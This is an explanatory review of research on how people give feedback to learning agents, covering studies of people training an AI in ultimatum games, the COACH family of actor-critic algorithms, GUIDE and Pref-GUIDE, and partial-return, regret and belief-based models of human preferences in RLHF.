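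Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half of them supposedly from an AI and half from people. In the first experiment, 110 were told that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session, and a control group of 103 was told nothing about training. Those training the AI rejected more offers of $3 or less (p = 0.01), although each rejection could cost them money. In the second experiment, some participants were told that only other people would face the AI they trained. They also rejected more low offers than the control group (p < 0.001), and about as many as those who expected to face the AI themselves.

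People kept the habit even when they were no longer training an AI. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), which reports five such studies, participants returned for another session (two or three days later, according to the news site GovTech) and learned that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI the first time kept playing the same way.

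The evidence that people reject low offers to deliberately teach the AI about fairness is thin. The stakes were tiny, since rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents. The training groups, unlike the control group, also saw a webcam symbol in every round and may have behaved better because they felt watched. Nobody told participants how the AI would learn from their choices. Kool himself cautions, in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, that the researchers did not ask about motives and that people may not have been thinking about future consequences. A later paper by Treiman and colleagues, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), supports his caution. Its participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals, and they tended to reject low offers even though accepting them would have paid both immediately and later.

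The AI in these games never improved while people trained it, so the results don't show whether people adjust their standards as a learner progresses. They do show that people can choose differently depending on what they are told the choice is for. A labeller who knows that a model will learn from their answers may mark what they want the model to do, which may differ from what they would choose for themselves.

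### Should a learner assume that people are teaching?

If people mean their feedback as messages, it seems natural to build learners that interpret it that way. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Milli and Dragan ask what happens when a learner makes the wrong assumption about what people are doing. They study robots that infer a person's objective from the person's behaviour. A literal person simply pursues the objective, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that will teach it to a robot that takes behaviour literally. The robot can mistake either kind of person for the other.

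Milli and Dragan prove that it is worse to look for lessons in the behaviour of a literal person than to take a teacher literally. The definitions suggest why. For a literal person, the best robot is the one that assumes a literal person, so replacing it with one that looks for lessons can only make things worse. The pedagogic person, on the other hand, has adapted to the literal robot, so putting a teacher in front of that robot can only help. In symbols, if U is the payoff that person and robot share,

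U(literal person, pedagogic robot) ≤ U(literal person, literal robot) ≤ U(pedagogic person, literal robot)

Their experiments with human data agree with the theorem and show that the pedagogic assumption is sensitive to differences between real people and the teacher model.

This does not restore the case for the reward-maximiser, because "literal" here describes a person who pursues the objective directly and a robot that infers the objective by assuming the person does so, not a robot that collects praise. In the garden simulations, the action-signalling learners also learned both from trainers who arranged payoffs and from trainers who sent signals, while the reward-maximisers mostly needed payoffs.

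The theorem is more worrying for learners that infer more from feedback. Taking praise to mean "correct" is a modest assumption, but taking silence to mean "you know this by now", or criticism to mean "I expect better of you", requires the trainer to be following the learner's progress and choosing feedback accordingly. If the trainer has gone silent out of boredom, the learner will infer a message the trainer didn't intend.

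## Which algorithms can learn from feedback that shifts as the learner improves?

A learner can use a trainer's feedback without working out why praise fades or turns into criticism, as long as each piece of feedback changes its behaviour in the right direction. MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH ("convergent actor-critic by humans") to learn this way from feedback that matches the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than the learner's current average behaviour.

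Suppose a state has three actions with Q-values of 0, 5 and 10. Early in training, a learner picks them with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, so V = 0.5. Later, it picks them with probabilities 0, 0.1 and 0.9, so V = 9.5.

| Action | Q | Advantage for the early learner | Advantage for the later learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | −0.5 | −9.5 |
| Middle | 5 | +4.5 | −4.5 |
| Best | 10 | +9.5 | +0.5 |

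MacGlashan and colleagues use a similar case to show that the advantage reproduces three strategies from animal training. In *diminishing returns*, the trainer praises a good action less as it becomes a habit, just as the best action's advantage falls from 9.5 to 0.5. In *differential feedback*, the trainer gives higher marks for bigger improvements, so the early learner gets about twice as much for the best action as for the middle one. In *policy shaping*, the trainer praises a flawed action while it is an improvement and punishes it once it no longer is, as with the middle action here.

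They argue that all three are useful. Fading praise saves the trainer effort and removes the need for a separate training phase. Large marks show the learner what matters most, and policy shaping always gives it a direction to move in, even when there are too many possible policies to search.

Marks that match the advantage also average zero at every stage, because the baseline is the learner's own average. For the early learner, the average mark is 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 4.5 = 0. Human trainers don't balance their marks like this. In the garden experiments, people were still praising a dog that had walked perfectly for a week.

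### From a mark to a change in the policy

A COACH learner's policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ. The algorithm looks for the small change to θ that raises the expected return fastest. In the three-action state, the expected return is

V = Σ_a π(a) Q(a)

and its rate of change as θ changes, written ∇V, is

∇V = Σ_a ∇π(a) Q(a)

For a task with many states, the policy gradient theorem sums the same expression over all of them, weighting each by how often the learner visits it.

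The learner can't compute this sum directly, because it tries only one action at a time. But it can update θ using the action it took, and divide by that action's probability so that common actions don't count too often. If α is the size of the step, the update is

Δθ = α × (∇π(a) / π(a)) × Q(a)

which points in the right direction on average.

Subtracting the same number v from every action's Q leaves the average update unchanged, whatever v is. The action probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero and v × Σ_a ∇π(a) = 0. Choosing v = V turns Q into the advantage.

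In a standard actor-critic algorithm, one component (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) estimates their advantages from rewards. COACH has no critic. It uses the trainer's mark, f, in place of the critic's estimate:

Δθ = α × (∇π(a) / π(a)) × f

Suppose each action has a score, and its probability is proportional to e^score. COACH then changes each score, on average, in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage. For the early learner, this product is −0.45 for the worst action, +0.45 for the middle one, and 0 for the best one, which the early learner never tries. For the later learner, the values in the same order are 0, −0.45 and +0.45. COACH therefore correctly makes the middle action more likely at first and less likely later.

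### What does the trainer have to get right?

MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the average mark for each action equals Q^π(s,a) − v(s). Here v can be anything that doesn't depend on the action, so the trainer doesn't need to use the learner's current policy as the baseline. A trainer who always gave the three actions 0, 5 and 10 would teach the learner correctly, and so would one who became stricter every day, as long as they lowered the marks for every action in a state by the same amount. COACH therefore works whether or not the baseline moves.

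The differences in feedback between actions do have to be right, and the right differences depend on what the learner would do next. A steep path may be a shortcut for a skilled robot but make a clumsy one fall. If the trainer overrates a clumsy robot and praises it for taking the path, COACH will make the robot take it more often.

Trainers can easily misjudge whether a robot is learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 papers on robot teaching and found that people infer learning mainly from visible behaviour. In three of the studies, the robots were not learning, but their scripted movements, gaze and responsiveness made them seem to adapt, and people changed how they taught in response. Trainers can also miss real learning, because a robot can update its policy for some time before its behaviour changes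 noticeably.

### Training a robot with a games controller

A robot that chooses an action every 33 milliseconds leaves a trainer no time to mark each one. The real-time version of COACH applies each mark to what the robot was doing six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds, to allow for the trainer's reaction time. It also spreads the mark over earlier actions with an eligibility trace, e, which is a fading record of what the robot has done. At each step,

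e ← λe + ∇π(a) / π(a)

θ ← θ + αfe

The number λ controls how fast the record fades. At λ = 0.95, an action loses half its weight in about 0.45 seconds, while at λ = 0.9999 this takes almost four minutes. When the trainer gives no feedback, f is zero and the policy does not change.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. One of them trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller, whose buttons gave feedback of +1, −1 and +4. The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, including the time to check that it worked. Four of these were following a pink ball, hiding from it, approaching it when it was far but backing away when it was near, and going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder.

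The trainer taught the fifth behavior, driving to the cylinder, with a technique borrowed from animal training. They first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave a single mark of +4. The +4 button used the slow-fading trace, so the mark reinforced the whole journey. Afterwards, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

This study shows that COACH can work on a physical robot with a noisy camera. It doesn't show how well ordinary people could train the robot, since the trainer co-wrote the paper and deliberately used the strategies that COACH was built for. The results are also qualitative, with no scores to compare.

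### Why can praise make TAMER unlearn?

TAMER, the older algorithm, learned only the three simple behaviours on the same robot, and it tended to forget earlier lessons when it learned new ones. It treats an action's value as fixed, so it fits one model to all the feedback and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback.

MacGlashan and colleagues built a case in which this reliably fails. They first trained the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large total. Then they trained it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

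If the model predicts 6 for staying and 4 for moving, a single reward of 1 lowers the prediction for staying because 1 is less than 6. Once that prediction drops below 4, the robot moves. Under COACH, any positive mark for staying makes staying more likely.

A trainer whose praise fades would keep causing this problem. In the three-action example, suppose TAMER records 4.5 for the middle action early in training. By the time the learner usually takes the best action, the trainer gives only 0.5 for it. TAMER compares the two marks and goes back to the middle action. Within either column of the table the marks rank the actions correctly, but a mark from one column can't be compared with a mark from the other. (The same difficulty arises when developers pool labels from early and late learners.)

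### When feedback doesn't match the algorithm

In the conference version of their paper, MacGlashan and colleagues also compared three algorithms using simulated trainers. The third, Q-learning, is a standard method that tries to maximise the sum of future rewards. The learner had to cross an 8 × 5 grid while avoiding six penalty squares on the direct route. Each algorithm trained 99 times with each kind of feedback.

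| Algorithm | Rewards from the task itself | Marks for correct steps | Advantage under the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Learned well | Did poorly, because it avoided ending the episode | Slow, with 14% of runs still doing badly after 100 episodes |
| TAMER | Could fail to learn | Learned well, slightly better than COACH | 29% of runs never reached the goal in 100 episodes |
| COACH | Poor without a trace, reasonable with one | Learned well | Best of the three |

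COACH was the only algorithm tested that could learn from all three kinds of feedback, though it needed an eligibility trace to learn from task rewards. However, the simulated trainer had access to the learner's exact policy, which a person would not have.

The TAMER result is also hard to interpret. According to the update rule in the paper, this simplified TAMER added each mark to a running total instead of moving a prediction towards it, so a small positive mark couldn't lower the total. Unless the printed rule is a mistake, TAMER's failures here must have had a different cause from the unlearning on the robot.

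### Replaying old marks

The original COACH relied on hand-built image features. Deep COACH, by Arumugam and colleagues, uses a neural network that learns from raw images in the video game Minecraft. Two of the researchers trained it to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 pieces of feedback.

The original COACH did badly on both tasks. It sometimes gave one action such a high probability that no amount of feedback could change its choice. Deep COACH includes a term that keeps the actions' probabilities close together, so a few pieces of feedback can change which action is most likely.

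Deep COACH also uses each mark many times. It stores the mark with up to ten of the steps that led to it, and replays random samples from this store throughout training. The learner's policy will have changed in the meantime, so the algorithm multiplies each replayed step by a correction:

π_now(a) / π_then(a)

This corrects for a change in how likely the learner is to take the action, but not for a change in how the trainer would mark it. In the three-action example, the middle action has a probability of 0.1 early and late, so the correction is exactly 1 and Deep COACH would replay the early praise at full strength, even though the trainer would now criticize the action.

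The store had no size limit, so early marks never dropped out. Late in training, the agent sometimes briefly cut through the middle of the room after replaying old experience. Arumugam and colleagues attribute these lapses to catastrophic forgetting, in which new updates to a network overwrite what it learned before. Outdated marks may also have contributed, but the experiment couldn't separate the two causes.

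Both versions of COACH always take the most probable action, so that the trainer can follow what the learner is doing. This hides gradual progress, because the trainer sees the same bad action whether its probability is 90% or 55%. A trainer who judged behaviour only against what they had already seen would have no reason to give feedback to an agent that kept making the same mistake, since it would never be doing worse than usual. In Minecraft the trainers did punish such mistakes, and on the block task most of their feedback was negative early in training. People in the dog experiment also punished the "alright" dog for its usual detour. Punishing repeated mistakes in this way doesn't match the advantage, but it may be what gets a stuck learner to change its behaviour.

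*From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) describes another method, D-COACH, which learns from corrections rather than praise and keeps only recent ones because older ones can become outdated. Suppose a robot arm reaches to position 2 when it should reach to 10. The trainer tells it to go further, and D-COACH records a target of 3. Once the arm has learned to reach 9, replaying that old target would pull it back.

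A later version, BD-COACH, trains a model to predict the trainer's correction from the state and the action the robot took. "Further" remains the right correction for an arm at position 2 even as the robot improves. Praise is harder to preserve in this way because nobody records the standard the trainer judged by.

### Discounting, and praise that never fades

MacGlashan and colleagues' proof is about discounted return, but their algorithm, COACH, never uses the discount factor γ. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where this can matter. Going left gives a reward of 4 immediately and 10 a step later, while going right gives 10 immediately. Left is better only if 4 + 10γ is more than 10, that is, if γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it can learn to go left even when γ is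 below 0.6 and right is better.

In their abstract, Shah and colleagues report that COACH can behave suboptimally when the feedback is the task's own rewards, marks for correct actions, or advantages. In the paper, they argue this only for the first two. They accept that COACH should converge with advantages, which makes sense because an advantage already takes discounting into account.

Shah and colleagues' variant, episodic COACH (E-COACH), multiplies the mark at step t by γ^t and credits it in full to every earlier action in the episode as well as the current one. Each action therefore receives credit for its own mark and all later ones. If the marks are task rewards, this total averages Q^π, as the policy gradient requires. If they are advantages, which compare an action with the learner's own average, the later marks average zero and only the action's own mark remains. Shah and colleagues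 prove that E-COACH converges in both cases.

They also prove it for trainers who give 1 for each correct action and 0 for each wrong one. They treat the marks as rewards and point out that the target policy earns the maximum, a 1 at every step forever. But many tasks end, and the marks end with them. In the garden task, the walk home is worth about 3.9, while circling forever would be worth about 67, even more than before because wrong steps no longer lower the total. E-COACH maximises total marks, so a trainer who never stopped praising correct steps could teach it to circle.

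A long trace creates a similar risk for the original COACH. The trace credits each action with the feedback that follows it, multiplied by λ for each step of delay, just as a reward-maximiser with discount factor λ would. With a short trace, praise mainly reinforces the last few actions, but with a long one, COACH also learns to favour actions that lead to more praise later. This is harmless if the feedback consists of advantages, because later advantages average zero, but feedback from people who keep praising correct steps averages above zero.

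Shah and colleagues' simulations on a 10 × 10 grid agree with their proofs. TAMER had difficulty learning from both rewards and advantages. Q-learning did well with feedback that marked correct actions, although it had done poorly with similar feedback in the earlier comparison because it avoided ending the episode. Details such as when praise stops may therefore determine which algorithm looks best.

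### Real-time feedback since 2024

Researchers still often treat feedback as an advantage. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024), which extends Deep COACH to noisy feedback, does this, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, recommends it when feedback depends on the learner's competence. But *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), one of the largest human studies in this area, used feedback as a reward. In that study, 50 people with no knowledge of the algorithm trained agents to bowl, find treasure in a maze, and catch an opponent at hide-and-seek.

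In GUIDE, participants rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse over a scale. Each rating was added to the task's reward, while a second network learned to predict the ratings. After ten minutes, the participants stopped rating and the network supplied the ratings for another ten minutes. In the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than the same learning algorithm's without human feedback.

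Using ratings as rewards can create positive reward cycles, but the task's own rewards probably prevented them here. Each step in the maze carried a 1-point penalty, and finding the treasure earned 10 points. If a rating can add at most 1 point per step, even constant praise only cancels the penalty for wandering, so the learner still earns more points by finding the treasure.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that people's criteria often change during training, but their prediction network relies on a fixed link between what the agent does and the rating it gets. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) try to remove this assumption using the ratings from the same 50 people. They suspect that trainers first reward an agent for exploring and later expect it to head for the goal.

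As evidence, they show that the same person often gave very different ratings to clips that looked almost identical but came from different times in the session. This shows that the ratings were inconsistent, but not that standards rose. Lapses of attention or differences not visible in a short clip would produce the same pattern. A better test would be whether ratings of matched clips fell steadily over the session.

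Pref-GUIDE converts the ratings into comparisons. It takes ten consecutive clips, covering five seconds, and compares every pair, which gives 45 comparisons. The clip with the higher rating wins, but a difference of less than 5% of the rating scale counts as a tie. Ji and Chen then fit a reward model to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. If the trainer's standard hardly changes within five seconds, it cancels out of each comparison.

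In the three-action example, suppose the middle action gets three early marks of +4.5 and two late marks of −4.5, while the best action gets only late marks of +0.5. The middle action's average is 0.9, so a model that predicts average marks would rank it above the best action. Comparisons within short windows would show the middle action beating the worst one early and losing to the best one later, which is the correct order.

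With ratings from the 15 people who did best on a set of cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE beat GUIDE in all three games. With ratings from all 50 people, it was slightly worse than GUIDE at finding treasure. Ji and Chen then decided each comparison by a vote across the 50 people's reward models. This version did best overall, and in both maze games it beat a detailed reward designed by experts.

Pref-GUIDE did worse when Ji and Chen removed the five-second limit, as one would expect if people's standards drift. But clips from the same few seconds also tend to show similar situations, which may make them easier to compare. Pref-GUIDE changes only what happens after the person stops giving feedback. Until then, it adds their shifting ratings to the reward just as GUIDE does.

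Short windows can't remove a baseline that varies between situations. An agent might get +0.5 for the best action in a corridor it has nearly mastered, and a few seconds later +4.5 for a mediocre action in a room where it still performs poorly. Pref-GUIDE would label the mediocre action as better. If ratings are advantages, its reward model will partly learn where the agent was improving instead of which behaviour is good. Neither GUIDE nor Pref-GUIDE was tested against COACH, so we don't know whether treating the ratings as advantages would have worked better.

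Comparing two actions in the same state avoids this problem. *OHP-RL* (2026) does this for robots that handle objects. When a person takes over from the robot, the algorithm records the person's action as preferred and the robot's as rejected, then moves the policy towards the first and away from the second. Any baseline that depends only on the state cancels out of the comparison. However, the person may still decide when to step in based on what they expect of the robot.

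Another approach is to hold the trainer's standard steady. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) shows people four clips they have already scored whenever they score a new one, and lets them revise the old scores. In a small test, about 300 scores were enough to teach a simulated robot to press a button. The test did not measure whether seeing the earlier clips kept people's standards from drifting.

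Feedback can also become outdated even when the judge's standard stays the same, because a learner makes different mistakes as it improves. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) tracked the failures of a small language model at three stages of training and found that the common types of error changed in all four test environments. Its method trains an AI critic alongside the learner so that the criticism changes as the mistakes do.

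## What do people weigh when they choose between two behaviours?

A labeller who compares two short clips of a delivery van might add up what happens in each one, such as the fuel it uses and the coins it collects. They might also look at where the van ends up and ask whether a good driver would have gone there. The partial return model, which most RLHF methods assume, allows only for the adding up. For two segments A and B,

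P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σr_A − Σr_B)

where Σr_A is the sum of the rewards inside segment A, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022; journal version 2024), give two cases where predicting people's choices from partial return seems wrong. In the first, an agent on a grid loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that labellers will choose each one half the time.

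In the second case, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other clip, a car is about to crash at the start but escapes with a scrape. The scrape brings a small penalty, while the first clip ends before any penalty occurs, so the partial return model predicts that people will prefer the car that is about to hit the wall.

### Judging by departures from the best decision

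Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. If V* and Q* are values under the optimal policy, the regret of one step is

V*(s) − Q*(s,a)

This is what the learner gives up by taking action a, even if it acts perfectly afterwards. The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps, and people tend to prefer the segment with less of it:

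P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

When every action has a certain outcome, the values of the states in the middle cancel, which leaves

regret = V*(start) − (Σr + V*(end))

Suppose the agent on the grid starts five steps from the goal, so V* is −5. If it takes two steps towards the goal, it gets a reward of −2 and has three steps left, so the total is still −5 and the regret is 0. If it takes two steps away, it gets the same reward but has seven steps left, so the total is −9 and the regret is 4. The regret model predicts that people will choose the clip where the agent moves towards the goal about 98% of the time.

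Suppose a scrape is worth −1 and a crash −100. The first car starts out safe, in a state worth 0, and ends in a state worth −100, so its regret is 100. The second starts in a state where a scrape is the best possible outcome, and it only scrapes, so its regret is 0.

The regret of a step is the negative of its advantage under the optimal policy. Unlike the advantage used in COACH, regret doesn't change as the learner improves, so it can't explain why the dog's history affected people's feedback on the detour.

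The two models agree when both segments start in the same state, have outcomes that don't depend on chance, and run to the end of the task. They also differ little for most language-model training, because a labeller usually judges a single decision, the whole answer (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*). The choice between the models matters more for robots, games and language models that work through many steps.

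### The delivery grid

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Each move lowers the van's score by 1 on ordinary road and by 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the run.

Mechanical Turk workers learned these amounts as sums of money and practised driving the van. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for poor answers to questions about the task and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 preferences.

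The researchers gave each model the true rewards, fitted only their scale, and tested its predictions on choices not used in the fitting. The test loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The last column below converts the loss back into a typical probability.

| Basis of the prediction | Test loss | Typical probability of the actual choice |
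|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Fitted mix of start value, partial return and end value | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted people's choices modestly better than partial return did, but much of what people chose remained unpredictable under any of these models. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the fitted mix had a weight of 0.94 on the value of the end state and −0.53 on the value of the start state. Under the regret model, these would be 1 and −1. This suggests that people gave the end state about as much weight as the regret model does, but made only about half the allowance for where the van began. They would tend to mark down a van that started in a bad spot, even if it then drove perfectly.

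There is firmer evidence that people considered more than the rewards in the clip. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people's choices still correlated with how much each clip improved the van's prospects (p < 0.0001).

The researchers deliberately included many pairs of clips on which the two models disagree, so regret's advantage might be smaller for ordinary clips. But they also designed the game so that bad driving was easy to spot and the best route was hard to find, which made it difficult to judge by regret.

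The participants had also learned the reward function before they chose, so the study shows how people choose between behaviours when they know the rewards. They may judge behaviour differently when the goals are their own. The study also can't show whether people's standards change as a learner progresses, because the clips showed a van with no history and no sign of learning.

### Newer groups of labellers

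Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have since collected more choices of this kind. They mainly wanted to influence how people choose, but each experiment had a control group that they did not try to influence. The largest control group appears to be the 2022 participants again, since both datasets have 50 people and 375 preferences from a second round of collection. The table shows how many choices each model predicted correctly for three newer groups when it always picked the segment with the better score.

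| Control group | People | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery grid, first new group | 10 | 53.7% | 68.8% |
| Delivery grid, second new group | 9 | 54.8% | 69.9% |
| Space game with different rewards | 10 | 60.0% | 72.9% |

Regret did better by 13 to 15 percentage points in all three groups. Most of these clips showed randomly chosen moves, so regret's advantage doesn't seem to depend on hand-picked disagreements. However, there were only 29 people, and all had learned the rewards beforehand and passed a comprehension test.

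Other participants learned one of two rules for choosing. The first used the "score so far", which is partial return. The second used the "biggest possible final score", which adds the best score still available to the score so far. Participants then rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). On the delivery grid, the average was 4.2 for the first rule and 6.3 for the second. But the game's goal was to maximise the score, so the second rule may have appealed to people because it sounded like the goal.

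Some researchers rely on these findings when they simulate labellers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites Knox and colleagues as a reason to avoid partial return when generating simulated preferences. Such studies assume that people look ahead, so their results are not further evidence that people do.

### What can a learner recover from the choices?

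Knox and colleagues also used the human choices to train policies. They hid the true rewards, fitted a reward function to the choices under each model, and computed the best policy for that function. On their scale, a policy that moves at random scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1.

With about 180 or more preferences, both models always produced a policy that scored above 0.9, though the regret model's policy usually scored slightly higher. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced a policy above 0.9 more often.

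Partial return did this well only because the researchers collected a second round of preferences to help it, adding pairs in which, for example, one clip reached the end of the task sooner than the other. When they fitted it to the 1,437 preferences from the first round alone, the resulting policy scored −12.7, far worse than random moves. The policy learned from the same data using regret scored 0.999.

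This failure is an identifiability problem. A preference model is identifiable if unlimited labels that follow it, covering every pair of segments of a given length, would be enough to work out which policies are optimal. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the labels show which segments tie for best. Those segments contain exactly the actions that an optimal policy can take.

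Partial return is not identifiable in general. Suppose an agent can choose a safe action worth 0, or a gamble with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The agent should take the gamble if the win is 11, which makes it worth 0.5 on average, but should choose the safe action if the win is 9, which makes the gamble worth −0.5.

| What the clip shows | Partial return, win of 11 | Partial return, win of 9 | Regret, win of 11 | Regret, win of 9 |
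|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble that wins | 11 | 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safe action | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gamble that loses | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0.5 |

A labeller who always chooses the higher partial return will rank the winning gamble first, the safe action second and the losing gamble last, whether the win is 11 or 9. These labels therefore can't show whether the agent should gamble, however many there are. A labeller who judges by regret ignores whether the gamble won or lost, and prefers it to the safe action when the win is 11 but not when the win is 9.

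Labellers' mistakes could in principle supply the missing information. If people erred exactly as the logistic formula describes, they would choose the safe action over the winning gamble about 17 times in a million when the win is 11, and about 123 times in a million when it is 9. But nobody collects enough labels to measure such rare mistakes, and real mistakes may not follow the formula. One simulation used ten grids, with 3,000 noisy comparisons on each, where some exits had an even chance of winning 1,000 or losing 50. Regret led to a near-optimal policy on every grid, and partial return on none.

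To label by regret, people must prefer a sensible risk that turned out badly over a safe choice that lost nothing. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or the outcome, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they use.

### Adding a constant to every reward

The first round of delivery data has a problem that doesn't depend on chance. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. If we add 2 to every reward, it gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. But when two clips have the same number of steps, the addition raises both clips' total rewards equally, so the partial return model predicts the same preferences as before, even if labellers make mistakes.

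In the first round, both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before the task ended. The choices therefore couldn't show whether an extra move cost or earned money, so the fitted reward function could make it profitable for the van to drive around forever. The extra pairs helped because some of their clips ended early, and the researchers set the reward for anything after the end of the task to zero. This gave the fitted rewards a reference point, but it also assumed that people assign no value to anything the van might do after finishing.

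The regret model doesn't need this assumption. Adding the constant changes which actions are optimal, so it also changes which segments have the least regret.

A third gap affects segments with only one step, and RLHF usually treats a language model's answer as a single step. The partial return of a single step doesn't depend on the discount factor, so the labels contain no information about how much future rewards should count.

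Identifiability describes how informative labels would be if people followed a model perfectly. It doesn't show that people follow it, and it assumes that labellers who use regret know the best action.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

A third model, change in expected return, scores a segment by how much it improves the learner's prospects:

change in expected return = Σr + V*(end) − V*(start)

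If the outcome of every action is certain, this is regret with the sign reversed. The delivery grid had no random events, so its results support both models equally.

The models differ when luck is involved. In the gamble with a win of 11, the start is worth 0.5 because the best choice is to gamble. The winning gamble scores 10.5, the safe action −0.5 and the losing gamble −10.5. Partial return ranks them in the same order, so a labeller who always chose the higher score would again leave the learner unable to tell whether to gamble. But people may judge this way, for example when they blame a driver for a reasonable risk that turned out badly.

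Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues created a version of the delivery game where the models predict different choices. Its tunnels send the van to another tunnel at random, so entering one can be a good decision with a bad result. They tested whether the wording of the question could shift people's choices, with ten people per group. Neither wording produced a significant shift towards the model it was meant to encourage, and the experiment doesn't show which model describes people better.

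The newer control groups on the ordinary grid and in the space game don't show how much allowance people make for a bad start. Both clips in a pair began in the same state, so the value of the start cancelled out. The regret model did well in those groups, but so would any model that adds the optimal value of the end state to the partial return. The evidence on bad starts therefore still comes from the 2022 data.

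### When the labeller is wrong about what happens next

Regret and change in expected return both assume that the labeller can judge how well an optimal learner would do from any state. *SP3O* (2026) argues that this demands a lot of labellers, and proposes a model between partial return and regret that counts the value of the state where a segment ends but requires less knowledge of how the environment works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that people build AI systems partly to make decisions that people can't make well.

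They use an alternative called the bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = Σr + V(end)

Here V is what the labeller expects to follow from the end state. This expectation may be wrong, and it need not assume optimal behaviour.

Suppose a robot on a grid should reach some treasure quickly. A labeller wrongly believes that the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure. The labeller therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves to the left-hand edge. A learner that models the grid correctly, and assumes that the labeller does too, will infer from this choice that moving left carries a large reward, even though the labeller only wanted the robot to reach the treasure quickly.

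The bootstrapped return model can separate rewards from V because it counts rewards at every step but V only once, at the end of the clip. When two clips end in the same state, V cancels and the choice depends only on the rewards along the way. Choices between clips that end in different states then show what the labeller expects from each state. In the treasure example, the fitted V is high at the left-hand edge, while the fitted reward comes from reaching the treasure.

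Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a pair of r and V matches all of a person's choices between clips, then r ranks endless futures as the person does. The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that a reward function can express which endless futures the person prefers. The second is that the person imagines some way events will continue, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the endless future that would follow from it. In that imagined future, the starting point must also stop mattering in the long run.

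The proof avoids the problem with the gamble by relying on clips of every length. A long clip with many wins and losses can show whether gambling is worthwhile on average, whereas a clip of a single gamble shows only one outcome.

In a test of the method on a 5 × 5 grid, two simulated people wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but one believed it could pass through the outer walls. The learner recovered nearly the same reward function from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward scale. Learning was faster when the clips ended in the same state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same formula for choices, but with the optimal value function in place of the labeller's own expectations.

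Apparently no one has published a test of whether the bootstrapped return predicts real people's choices better than regret does. Such a test would be difficult because a V that can take any value will fit many patterns of choice. For a fair test, researchers would need to measure what each labeller expected, or change those expectations by giving the labeller information.

The labeller's expectations may also depend on who they imagine will act next. If they imagine an expert taking over at the end of the clip, V stays the same as the learner improves, but if they imagine the learner carrying on, V rises as the labeller's opinion of the learner improves. Marklund and Van Roy's method fits a single V to all the labels, so it can't represent this change. The belief-based model can, because its formula includes the labeller's idea of the learner.

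## Do labellers' beliefs about the learner's ability change their preferences?

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that people's preferences depend on what they think the learner is capable of. In an example like theirs, two roads lead to the same town, a short one along a cliff and a longer one through a valley. A driver who never slips should take the cliff road, but a clumsy one should not.

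The regret model can't represent this, because it judges each decision by how an optimal driver would go on from it. The belief-based model replaces the optimal policy with b, the policy that the labeller imagines the learner will follow. A segment's score is the sum of its advantages under b:

score = Σ A^b(s,a)

The gap between two scores then determines the probability of each choice in the usual way.

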